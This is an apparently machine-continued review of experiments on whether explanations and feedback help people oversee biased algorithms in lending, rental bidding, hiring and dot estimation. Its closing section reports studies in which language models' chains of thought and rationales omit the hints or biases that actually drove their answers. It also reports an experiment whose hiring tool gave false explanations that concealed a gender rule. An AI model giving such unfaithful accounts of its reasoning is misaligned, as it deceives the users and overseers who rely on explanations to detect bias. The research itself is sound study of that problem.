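- Some people may have typed zero to get past the task quickly, hoping that the next one would be easier. They didn't know that every round would be about dots, so this fits the decline better.
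- People may have taken the explanation as an instruction to copy the algorithm's method. But then their guesses should have been close to the algorithm's estimate, and they were not.
- They may have thought that they had to guess the number of dots inside the three squares. But the low guesses were mostly below that number too.
- They may have thought that they had to guess the average number of dots in one square. This fits the numbers, but someone would have to read the explanation carefully enough to understand the average and still badly misunderstand the task.

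None of these reasons explains the harm that remained after the researchers removed the low guesses. One possibility is that some people correctly concluded that the advice was too low and then added too much, while others got bored or confused. That would have made guesses more spread out with the explanation. They were slightly more spread out, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.095). Biermann and colleagues say their experiment was not designed to find the mechanism, which is the other reason they now avoid saying the explanation did harm.

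Whether to leave out the low guesses depends on what caused them. If the explanation made people misunderstand the task, the low guesses are part of its effect, and an employer who used a similar explanation would want to know about them. If online workers guessed low because they were trying to finish quickly, their guesses reveal little about how a doctor or loan officer would react. The more cautious wording therefore seems reasonable. In both analyses, the explanation did not make people more accurate, even though it showed them exactly where the algorithm went wrong.

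### What feedback changed

Feedback could have improved people's guesses in two ways. People could have seen from the right answers that the algorithm guessed too low, and corrected for it. They could also have used the previous answer as a reference point, without learning anything about the algorithm. For example, if the last picture had 1,500 dots and the next one looks about a third fuller, 2,000 is a sensible guess whatever the algorithm estimates. Biermann and colleagues (2022) thought this second explanation was the main reason for the improvement. They observed that people were poor at guessing the absolute number of dots, but good at judging how much it had changed since the previous round.

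The round-by-round figures in the 2025 paper show how much of the change happened before people saw the advice. The table gives the average distance from the advice for first and final guesses, calculated from those figures. It leaves out the first round because people made those guesses before receiving any feedback.

| Group | First guess | Final guess |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Explanation | 0.71 | 0.81 |
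| Feedback | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Explanation and feedback | 0.86 | 0.95 |

People with no aid moved a long way towards the algorithm's advice when they revised their guesses, while people with the explanation moved away from it. People with feedback hardly moved, but their first guesses were already further from the advice than those of people with no aid. Much of the effect of feedback had therefore happened before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that picture.

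On average, people with feedback moved slightly towards the advice, although it was consistently too low. Someone who had clearly understood the bias would have had little reason to do this. But they moved much less than people with no aid, so they gave the advice less weight. They may have learned that the advice was poor, or just become more confident in their own guesses. That confidence would have been justified, since their first guesses beat the algorithm on average in 14 of the 16 rounds.

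The researchers have described the effect of feedback inconsistently. In 2022, Biermann and colleagues wrote that people with feedback did not seem to understand the algorithm's quality any better, but Walter wrote in the policy brief that feedback had improved people's ability to identify the bias. The 2025 paper says that feedback gave people information about the algorithm and their own ability, as well as a reference point for the next guess, and that the experiment can't separate the effects of these. Biermann and colleagues suggest adding a group that gets feedback but no advice. If that group became just as accurate as people who got both, the improvement would have little to do with recognising the algorithm's bias.

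The distinction matters because the reference point would be useless in many real decisions. Knowing that the last picture had 1,500 dots helps people judge the next one because the pictures are so similar, but a loan officer learns very little about one applicant from knowing that the previous one repaid a loan. To help the officer recognise a bias, feedback would have to reveal a pattern in the AI's errors over many cases, and this experiment does not show that people found such a pattern.

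### Learning by thought and learning by experience

Biermann and colleagues connect their results to a distinction from research on risky choices. In 1997, the economists Mikhail Myagkov and Charles Plott distinguished between people who can only think about a repeated decision and people who also experience its consequences. They argued that irrational behaviour should become rarer over time, but only when people experience the consequences. Later experiments have had mixed results. In some, people became more rational only with feedback, while in others, thinking about the same kind of choice repeatedly was enough.

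In the dot experiment, the explanation gave people something to think about, and feedback let them experience the results of trusting or distrusting the algorithm. Biermann and colleagues conclude that thinking was not enough to learn from, and that people need experience to get better at judging an algorithm. The first claim is well supported, at least for this explanation and this task. The second is less certain, because people who got feedback may have become better at guessing dots without becoming better at judging the algorithm. It also fits poorly with the results of people who got both the explanation and feedback. They had as much experience as the feedback-only group but were no more accurate than people who got neither.

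If experience really is necessary, many overseers will struggle to get it. A manager can always think through hypothetical decisions, but can't learn from experience when a decision happens only once, or when its consequences are unclear or take years to appear. Biermann and colleagues recommend telling decision-makers about outcomes when these become known fairly soon and the situation stays much the same. They point out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for Article 14 covered measures such as training and explanation but did not mention feedback. Walter recommends that overseers receive feedback on their past decisions, and that regulators require tests of whether human oversight works for each high-risk use. He also recommends that the law limit or prohibit oversight if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

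Revealing the right answer after each case is one form of feedback. Later sections discuss other experiments that gave people summaries of the AI's past errors or slowed the algorithm down.

### When the advice is only sometimes bad

In the four main groups, the advice was bad in every round, so always distrusting the algorithm would have been fairly reasonable. Real systems are often accurate for some cases and biased for others, like the hospital algorithm that understated how ill Black patients were. People who oversee such systems need to know when to trust them.

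Biermann and colleagues therefore added a fifth group of 302 people, who received both the explanation and feedback. In odd-numbered rounds, they saw pictures with the dots clustered in the centre, as before. In even-numbered rounds, the dots were evenly spread, so squares from the edges were representative and the algorithm's estimates were accurate. The algorithm never changed, so a participant who understood the explanation could look at each picture and predict whether the estimate would be accurate.

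People's final guesses were closer to the advice when it was good. When it was bad, their guesses were about as far from it as those of people who had both aids and saw only bad advice. Seeing the algorithm do well on some pictures did not make people trust it more on the others.

Biermann and colleagues contrast this with the earlier finding that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. They suggest that people in those experiments had no way to understand why the algorithm had gone wrong. Their own participants could see that the algorithm suited some pictures and not others, and kept using it where it worked.

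This result is encouraging, but the measure makes it look stronger than it is. When advice is accurate, any accurate guess will be close to it, even if the person ignored the advice. Suppose there are 2,000 dots and a participant with feedback guesses 1,800, based only on the previous answers. If the dots are evenly spread and the algorithm estimates 1,950, the distance from the advice is 0.08. If they are clustered and the algorithm estimates 1,200, the distance is 0.41. The participant behaved the same way in both cases, but seems to rely on the algorithm much more in the first. It would be better to test whether people moved further towards the advice between their first and final guesses when the advice was good.

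Everyone in this group also had both aids, so the experiment can't show whether people would have told good advice from bad with only one of them. The explanation didn't improve accuracy when the advice was always bad, but it might be more useful when people have to work out which pictures the algorithm gives good advice on.

### Is an algorithm's advice a "credence good"?

The 2022 version of the paper presented the experiment mainly as evidence for the broader claim that an algorithm's advice can be a credence good, which is economists' term for a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. People who eat organic vegetables, for example, can't tell from the taste whether the farmer followed the rules. By contrast, customers can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, once they have had it. Biermann and colleagues argued that policies such as the AI Act treat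 algorithmic advice as an experience good, because they are based on the assumption that users will notice when the advice is bad.

The evidence came from the group with no aid, who compared their own first guess with the algorithm's estimate 16 times and could in principle have noticed that the estimates were too low. But in all 16 rounds, their final guesses were closer on average to the advice than their first guesses, and the difference was statistically significant in 15 of them. The advice also influenced their next guesses. In the second round, first guesses clustered around the algorithm's estimate for the first picture.

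A few people did notice the bias, including one who wrote at the end that the algorithm "consistently underestimated the number of dots". But another person thought it was overestimating, and another wrote about quickly coming to depend on it.

However, moving towards the advice is not good evidence that people misjudged it. The advice was better than this group's average first guess in 14 of the 16 rounds, so it made sense for most of them to give it some weight. Biermann and colleagues reply that even people whose first guess was between the advice and the truth moved towards the advice, and so away from the truth. But without feedback, these people could not know that their guess was between the two, so it was still reasonable for them to compromise.

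In the dissertation, Biermann moved the credence-good argument to an appendix, where it remains in the 2025 paper, on the grounds that such results depend heavily on the task and setting. How far people follow an algorithm without help depends on how hard the task is and how good they are at it compared with the algorithm, so Biermann and colleagues prefer to draw conclusions from differences between groups. They concede that participants may have reasonably assumed that nobody would provide an algorithm worse than a person. They also acknowledge that critics might say people can't learn in this situation without feedback and an explanation, but answer that participants had a chance to learn because they repeated the task and made a guess before seeing the advice.

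Biermann and colleagues suggest that organisations audit their algorithms, for example by checking the training data, deliberately trying to make the algorithm fail, and running experiments with its users before adopting it. This proposal makes sense whether or not algorithms are called credence goods, because if users can't reliably judge an algorithm, an organisation can't count on them to report that it is biased. An auditor with the right answers for all 16 pictures could have found the dot algorithm's bias in a few minutes.

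## Do explanations of single predictions expose discrimination?

Nothing in the dot algorithm's explanation could have looked unjust, but explanations of lending or hiring systems usually list the factors behind one recommendation. If a bank's AI marks an applicant down for being a woman, "gender" should be on the list, and a loan officer who sees it there can object. Many people expect explanations to work this way. Schoeffer and colleagues quote a claim in a 2022 Forbes article that lenders and insurers were already using explanations to make sure their rates were fair.

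### How the lists are made

The simplest lists come from logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight. To score an applicant, the model multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results, which are the features' contributions. A total above zero means that the applicant will probably repay on time. Here is an invented applicant:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Employment: full-time | +0.4 |
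| Loan amount: $4,000 | +0.3 |
| Purpose: debt consolidation | +0.1 |
| Occupation: teacher's aide | −0.1 |
| State: Nevada | −0.2 |
| Gender: female | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.1 |

The model turns the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). This gives 48% here, so the model predicts that she will be late. Without the last row, the total would be +0.5 and the probability 62%. Her gender therefore changed the prediction, and anyone who reads the list carefully can work this out.

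More complicated models have no simple weights to read off, so developers often use methods called LIME and SHAP. These methods alter features or delete words, record how the output changes, and use that to estimate how much each feature or word contributed.

Now suppose that the last row reads "University: Bryn Mawr College, −0.6". The prediction and the harm are the same as with "Gender: female", but noticing the row is no longer enough. The reader also has to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college and suspect that this is why the AI marks its graduates down, rather than, say, the quality of the teaching.

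Some proxies are even harder to spot. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to a protected trait, from complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to it. For example, an applicant's occupation, state and reason for borrowing might together reveal her gender, even though none of them looks suspicious alone.

Amazon's abandoned CV-sorting tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of all-women's colleges. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations would have pointed to neutral-looking features such as technical skills and so concealed the role of gender. That seems too pessimistic for CVs that contained "women's", since a faithful explanation should have highlighted the word. But for the graduates, an explanation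 might have shown only the name of a college, without indicating that it was a women's college.

### A lending experiment with gender and a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared an AI that learned from loan applicants' gender with one that learned from their university, a proxy for gender. They started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, an American lending website. The data did not include gender, which US lenders are not allowed to consider, so the researchers invented a gender for each applicant, such that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They then gave each applicant a university that depended partly on gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges.

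The participants were 350 Americans recruited online. In each of two rounds, they judged five female and five male borrowers, one at a time. For each, they saw five facts about the loan and the borrower, along with either the borrower's gender or university, and the AI's prediction. Of the participants, 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The AI always predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time.

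The researchers measured fairness by parity:

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

The AI's own parity was 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. US guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. A participant who otherwise followed the AI could reach a parity of 1 by accepting one more woman. After each round, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the AI was fair across genders.

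Nobody mentioned bias before or during the first round. In that round, explanations lowered the gender AI's fairness rating by 0.89 points but made no clear difference to the university AI's. So explanations helped people detect the direct bias but not the indirect one.

However, explanations made participants' decisions less fair with both AIs. They reduced parity by 0.13 for the gender AI and 0.10 for the university AI, mainly because participants accepted fewer women (by 13 and 7 percentage points). Men's acceptance rates did not clearly change. So explanations helped participants detect the gender AI's bias but made them worse at correcting it. Participants still decided more fairly than the AI alone, with or without explanations.

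The explanations also raised accuracy, by about 4 points for the gender AI and 2 for the university AI. People who followed the bias predicted repayment slightly better because the researchers had built the data so that women really were late more often. A lender interested only in repayment might consider the explanations a success, though acting on the bias would be illegal.

People who said at the start that they trusted AI rated the university AI as fairer than others did, but initial trust had no clear link to ratings of the gender AI. People seem more willing to give an AI the benefit of the doubt when it uses a proxy.

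### What disclosing the bias changed

Between the rounds, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the AI had accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and explained the 0.8 threshold. About half of those with the university AI also saw a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other half read only that an AI can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race.

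The table shows how each aid changed the fairness rating and parity. An asterisk marks changes that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. "Link" means the chart connecting colleges with gender.

| Change | Rating, gender AI | Parity, gender AI | Rating, university AI | Parity, university AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
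| Disclosing bias, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing bias and link, no explanations | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclosing bias and link, with explanations | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.27* | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | – | – | −0.46* | +0.03 |

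For the gender AI, disclosure hardly changed the ratings of people who saw explanations, who had already rated it as unfair. Their acceptance rate for women rose by 8 points after disclosure, but the rise in parity was not statistically significant.

For the university AI, hearing about the bias had no clear effect without explanations. Learning the link as well made people rate the AI as less fair but didn't clearly improve their decisions. With explanations, hearing about the bias was enough to change both ratings and decisions, and the changes were larger for people who also learned the link. This is probably because the link identifies the women's colleges and the bar chart shows how much the AI has marked an applicant down for attending one. One participant wrote that a prediction was "unfair because it placed a strong negative value on the college".

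The last two rows show that people who had both explanations and disclosures were far more aware of the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. The disclosures had mostly undone the harm from the explanations. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for helping people notice a proxy bias, but not for producing fairer outcomes. They think disclosures may help if an organisation is going to show explanations anyway.

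The asterisks are not good evidence that disclosure works only alongside explanations, because the groups without explanations were smaller and the difference between +0.16 and +0.06 could easily be chance. Before the second round, all participants had also received some disclosure and answered a question about fairness across genders. Without a comparison group that had neither, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the disclosure and how much from the question.

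The participants' comments suggest why knowing the direction and size of the bias was not enough. One person with the university AI thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts. Some who had seen the link could not remember which colleges were mixed. Many acknowledged the bias but still agreed with the AI or answered "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". People saw the applicants one at a time, so even someone determined to accept another woman could not easily tell which woman most deserved it.

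People did make more equal parole decisions when Daish and colleagues showed them charts of a model's overall bias (discussed in a later section).

### Race and rental prices

*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) found a similar effect with race. Its data came from 459 online workers who played travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. For each Airbnb listing, participants saw 21 features, including the host's race, and a client's budget of $200 or $250. They earned half of what they saved from the budget if their bid at least matched the host's hidden asking price, and nothing if it was too low. The best strategy was to guess the asking price and bid just above it.

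Some participants had no AI, and the others saw price predictions from one of two AIs. The high-bias AI had learned from real prices without any fairness constraint, while the researchers had forced the low-bias AI to make similar predictions for Black and White hosts. Half of the participants with each AI also saw SHAP explanations, in which red shading marked features that raised the predicted price and blue shading marked features that lowered it. For the high-bias AI, the shading consistently showed a direct racial bias, with being Black lowering a host's predicted price by a relatively large amount.

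Ten listings came with AI advice. Two of them, shown one after the other, were nearly identical, but one had a Black host and the other a White host. The researchers told participants that the second listing was very similar to the first except for the host's race, and left the bid and the AI's prediction for the first listing on the screen.

The researchers measured each bid as a share of the budget, then subtracted the average bid to White hosts from the average bid to Black hosts. For the matched pair, the median difference was 0 without explanations and −0.036 with them, or about $7 less for the Black host on a $200 budget. Over all ten listings, the median difference was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them, or about $2 and $5 less for Black hosts. Both effects of the explanations were statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.032 and 0.025).

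The choice of AI mattered far more than the explanations. Over all ten listings, the median difference was −0.004 with the low-bias AI and −0.082 (about $16 on a $200 budget) with the high-bias one. The figures for explanations combine both AIs, so they don't show how much of the harm came from explaining the high-bias AI's predictions.

As in the lending experiment, participants could make money by following the bias. Among New York listings matched on size, reviews and neighbourhood, Black hosts charged an average of about $135 and White hosts about $162. A participant who bid less to Black hosts may have been trying to make money, but still treated them worse.

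### Did the explanations persuade people?

Both teams suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the AI's bias instead of questioning it. Comments from the lending experiment support this. Without explanations, participants relied on their own opinions of the universities, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". With explanations, they adopted the AI's assessments, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

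The rental experiment partly tests whether the explanations changed what people believed. After the ten listings with advice, participants bid on ten more without it. If the explanations had convinced them that Black hosts really charge less, they should have kept offering those hosts less, but the groups no longer differed. Either people had deferred to the AI without coming to believe that Black hosts charge less, or, as Wang and colleagues suggest, ten listings without feedback were too few for them to learn a pattern.

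Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to measure the attitudes through which explanations affect people's reliance on an AI. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. About half saw SHAP explanations, which made the AI seem more transparent. People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one more often. Apart from these two attitudes, finding the AI more transparent went with abandoning right answers less often.

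The balance between these two effects may vary, which could be why explanations help in some studies and harm in others. However, the researchers randomised only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so the links between these attitudes and people's decisions are only correlations. Car prices also involve no social bias, and people might be more suspicious in a task that does.

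Explanations seem to have this effect even without persuasive wording. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they also saw neutral explanations from a language model. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the most extreme wording may have put people off.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved decisions overall for people advised by an AI that combines several kinds of data. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. But they did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance). If explanations mainly make people agree more, they will help when the AI is usually right and do harm when its errors fall on one group.

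### Did people rely on the AI differently for different groups?

More agreement with a biased AI can widen the gap between women and men even if people treat both alike. Suppose a participant in the lending experiment follows every prediction that an applicant will repay and overrides 40% of the predictions that an applicant will be late, regardless of the applicant's sex. On average, this participant accepts 3.2 of the five women and 3.8 of the five men, a parity of 0.84. If an explanation cuts the overrides to 20%, the numbers fall to 2.6 and 3.4, and parity falls to 0.76.

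In this example, women's acceptance rate falls by 12 points and men's by 8. In the experiment, it fell by 13 points for women and only 4 for men with the gender AI, and by 7 points for women and 0 for men with the university AI. So people may also have deferred to the AI more when it rejected women, but the changes for men were too uncertain to tell.

Wang and colleagues looked for such differences directly by calculating how far the AI had pulled each bid from the average bid of people without AI, a measure much like the weight of advice. When the high-bias AI predicted a price below that average, it pulled bids to Black hosts down more strongly than bids to White hosts. With the low-bias AI, there was almost no difference.

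Explanations had an effect in the same direction, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). So there is good evidence that a more biased AI makes people rely on it differently by race, but only weak evidence that explanations do. The simpler account, that explanations increase agreement in general, may be enough to explain the results.

### When explanations increase overrides

In a study by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations made people disagree with an AI more often. The researchers recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for each right answer. All of them saw an AI's recommendation. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw highlighting from an AI that used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlighting from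 an AI that used only words that predict gender, such as "she" and "wife".

The researchers chose biographies for which both AIs gave the same recommendation, so the groups differed only in the highlighting. The AIs were right about eight of the 14 people. Their six errors all followed stereotypes, as they mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga published by the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-related. They also rated the AI less fair when the words were gendered, at 2.54 out of 5 against 3.53. But their decisions were not clearly more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and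 the differences could be due to chance. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 57.1%.

Highlighting changed the gap in error rates between men and women without changing accuracy. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the male ones. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to 9.7. Highlighting job-related words widened it, because people became more willing to accept recommendations that matched the stereotype.

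### Why a gendered word is a poor warning sign

A sign that a recommendation is wrong has to appear more often with wrong recommendations than with right ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of an error after seeing the word = odds before × P(word if wrong) / P(word if right)

The gendered AI used only gendered words, so participants were equally likely to see them highlighted whether it was right or wrong. The highlighting therefore didn't change the odds of an error, which remained six wrong recommendations to eight right ones. A participant who overrode a recommendation because "she" was highlighted was objecting to the AI's method. That objection may have been reasonable, but it didn't help them tell whether the woman was a professor.

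People could have done slightly better by looking for recommendations that matched the stereotype. But six of those 12 recommendations were wrong, so this strategy was no better than a coin toss, as the table of three simple strategies shows.

| Strategy | Correct, on average | Female professors taken for teachers | Male professors taken for teachers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 8 of 14 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
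| Toss a coin for the 12 stereotyped recommendations | 8 of 14 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Override all 12 | 8 of 14 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

Deciding by coin toss removes most of the gap without using any information about the applicants. The experiment's participants did something less extreme when they shifted some of the errors from women to men. This made the error rates more equal, but the decisions were no more accurate. Whether this counts as correcting the bias depends on whether fairness means equal error rates or better judgement of each person.

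Gendered words also don't reliably show whether the AI as a whole is fair, because an AI can use a protected feature in a way that benefits a disadvantaged group. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates how likely women are to reoffend. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people objected less to sensitive features after learning that these features made an AI more accurate or its error rates more equal.

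An AI that doesn't use gendered words isn't necessarily fair either. The AI that used job-related words made the same six stereotyped errors as the one that used gendered words, but participants rated it one point fairer.

A bar chart like the one for the invented loan applicant is somewhat more useful because it shows how much gender contributed. A loan officer can cover the gender bar and check whether the others still point to late repayment. This shows whether gender changed the recommendation, but not whether the recommendation was wrong.

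### Why the experiments point different ways

Highlighting gendered words in biographies made people override the AI more often, while showing a gender bar in the loan chart made them accept its rejections of women more often. This may be because the highlighted words were all gendered, which gave people no legitimate reason to agree with the AI. In the loan chart, gender was one of six features, and in the rental task, race was one of 21, so people could disapprove of the AI's use of gender or race and still find other reasons to follow it. One participant in the lending experiment reasoned this way: "The large amount of negatives aside from gender still point towards being late."

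Others may have just counted the bars. Goyal and colleagues describe a participant who agreed that a woman would be late, reasoning that she had more negative bars than positive ones, even though the positive bars would have outweighed the negative ones without the gender bar.

This account fits *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), in which people given the most explanatory information followed more of a discriminatory model's errors. But the loan and biography experiments also differed in other ways, including whether gender predicted the right answer. A direct test would show people the same bar for gender alone, with five other features, and with 20, and compare how often they override the AI.

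## Can an explanation hide the bias?

The loan charts in the lending experiment were faithful, so when the AI used gender, a bar showed how much. Developers can't always produce such a chart, because many systems are too complicated to explain exactly. Some explanations name factors that had little or nothing to do with the output.

An explanation can't reveal a bias if an unbiased system could have given the same one. Suppose a hiring system prefers men but always explains its choices by education, experience or references. A recruiter who reads that a woman had "weaker references" can't tell from this whether her gender counted against her.

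An explanation can also stop people from looking further. A recruiter who sees a system reject a strong candidate without a reason may compare the application with another candidate's to find out why. If the system gives "weaker references" as the reason, the recruiter already has an answer. Checking would confirm that the references are weaker, but they may have had no effect on the recommendation.

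Faithful explanations can also fail to help people recognize bias, as when the loan charts showed a college instead of gender. The next section discusses heatmaps that correctly showed an AI focusing on the wrong part of an X-ray.

### A hiring system that chose by gender

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, built a hiring system whose explanations concealed a gender bias. They recruited people online to play a hiring manager and choose between two candidates 60 times. Participants made the first 20 and last 20 decisions without help. For the middle 20, an "AI assistant" recommended one of the candidates. Kuhl and Bush excluded people who had contradicted themselves in the questionnaire or otherwise seemed careless, which left 294 of the 363 participants.

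For each candidate, participants saw a photo and scores from 2 to 10 for experience, references, soft skills and education. Only the photo showed the candidate's gender. In 14 of every 20 pairs, a man competed with a woman. In these pairs, the assistant, which was really a simple rule, always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to the others. In the six pairs with two men or two women, it recommended the candidate with the higher total score.

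About half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation. To produce it, the program picked a qualification on which the rejected candidate had scored lower, and Kuhl and Bush had matched the pairs so that there always was one. Here is an invented pair:

| | Candidate A (man) | Candidate B (woman) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 7 | 8 |
| References | 6 | 8 |
| Soft skills | 7 | 7 |
| Education | 8 | 6 |
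| Total | 28 | 29 |

The version that favours men recommends candidate A and gives the explanation, "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." This is false, because even with a perfect 10 for education, which would give B 33 points to A's 28, the rule would still choose the man. The rule would have chosen B if B had been a man, because it would then have compared the totals.

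When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Without seeing it, someone with no gender preference would make the same choice about half the time. The averages of the four groups ranged from 63% to 75%. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants followed the recommendation or how much they said they trusted the assistant.

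At the end, participants could answer the question "Did you notice anything about the AI tool?" Eight of the 294 mentioned a systematic bias. Fifty-one tried to work out how the assistant made its choices. Although they had seen the real pattern 14 times, they suggested explanations such as extra weight for education or soft skills, or a preference for the candidate on the left.

Still, some of the other 286 may have suspected a bias but not thought it worth mentioning. The question was optional and open-ended, and about a third of participants gave no answer or wrote that they had noticed nothing. A direct question, like the one in the experiment with German and Turkish applicants, would probably have drawn more reports.

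The experiment also can't show that the explanations hid the bias. Eight people are too few for a comparison between those who saw explanations and those who did not, and no group saw an explanation that truthfully named gender as a factor. Such an explanation might well have helped people notice the bias, as the gender bar did in the lending experiment.

### What happened when the advice stopped

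Kuhl and Bush also tested whether people picked up the assistant's bias. They measured how much more each participant favoured men in the last 20 decisions than in the first 20. To prevent qualifications from affecting the comparison, they used only pairs with equal total scores. Just 130 participants had seen such pairs in both phases.

People who had seen recommendations without explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had also seen explanations shifted towards the other gender. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

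Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked reactance (resistance to feeling pushed) and may have made people vaguely aware of the bias. If so, participants overcorrected, much like the students who turned slightly against a likeable speaker.

There are reasons to doubt this result, though. While the advice was on the screen, people with explanations followed it about as often as people without, and the supposed resistance appeared only after the advice was gone. Kuhl and Bush had predicted that people would move towards the assistant's bias, so the reversal surprised them. Each of the four groups in this analysis had only 31 to 37 people, and none had worked with an unbiased assistant, so it is unclear how much people's preferences would have drifted anyway. If a larger experiment finds the same result, it will mean that explanations changed which gender people favoured without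 making their choices fair.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

Kuhl and Bush knew that their explanations were false because they had written the rule. Nobody has written such a rule for a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, yet the model can justify any recommendation in fluent prose. "Reasoning models" write a long chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before answering. A model can also write a rationale after answering. Neither kind of text necessarily matches the process that produced the answer.

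To test whether an explanation hides a bias, researchers usually add something that could sway the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding a hint that points to D, such as a remark that a professor believes D is right. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change. If its explanation argues for D only from the subject matter, without mentioning the hint, the explanation is unfaithful. To test for social bias in the same way, researchers can change "James" to "Emily" on a CV and, if the recommendation changes, check whether the explanation mentions gender.

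*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out more precisely what a faithful chain of thought requires. Anything in the prompt that affects the answer should do so by way of the reasoning. This gives three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning contains everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer.
- **Necessity:** the model needs the reasoning to reach the answer.

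A rationale that leaves out the effect of the name "Emily" is incomplete. The necessity condition covers a different problem, in which a model answers directly from the prompt without using its reasoning, however well that reasoning fits the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer by editing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut a Claude model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after every edit, the model probably did not depend on the reasoning.

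*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that an explanation can hide a bias. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy on some tasks fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. On questions designed to test for social bias, their explanations justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

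Reasoning models did better, but they still usually didn't mention the hints they had used. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Those models are now old. The more recent *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can run. The models answered 498 questions with six types of misleading hint, and the researchers analyzed the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. (A few of these may be coincidences, since a model can pick the same wrong answer without the hint.) They compared the model's thinking, which typically ran to thousands of words or word fragments, with the answer a user would see. The two differed in faithfulness in 55.4% of cases. The rate varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for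 Step-3.5-Flash.

When a model's internal reasoning differs from its visible output, the reasoning may be the better one to read. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work suggesting that it may be more faithful. But users often can't read it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning. If a summary left out a hint or an applicant's gender, users wouldn't see it even if the original reasoning had mentioned it.

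Hint tests can detect when a model's explanation leaves out a factor that researchers planted, but not one that nobody has thought of. A model could pass every hint test and still mark down applicants from certain towns, with no sign of this in its explanations.

### Written rationales and rejected ideas

Rationales can influence people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a language model's arguments for an answer, against it, or both.

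In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rationales on a real selection process, working with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They took 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on fairer access to health care and asked 228 people to decide which should go on to the next round. Of the 228 people, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the rest were students.

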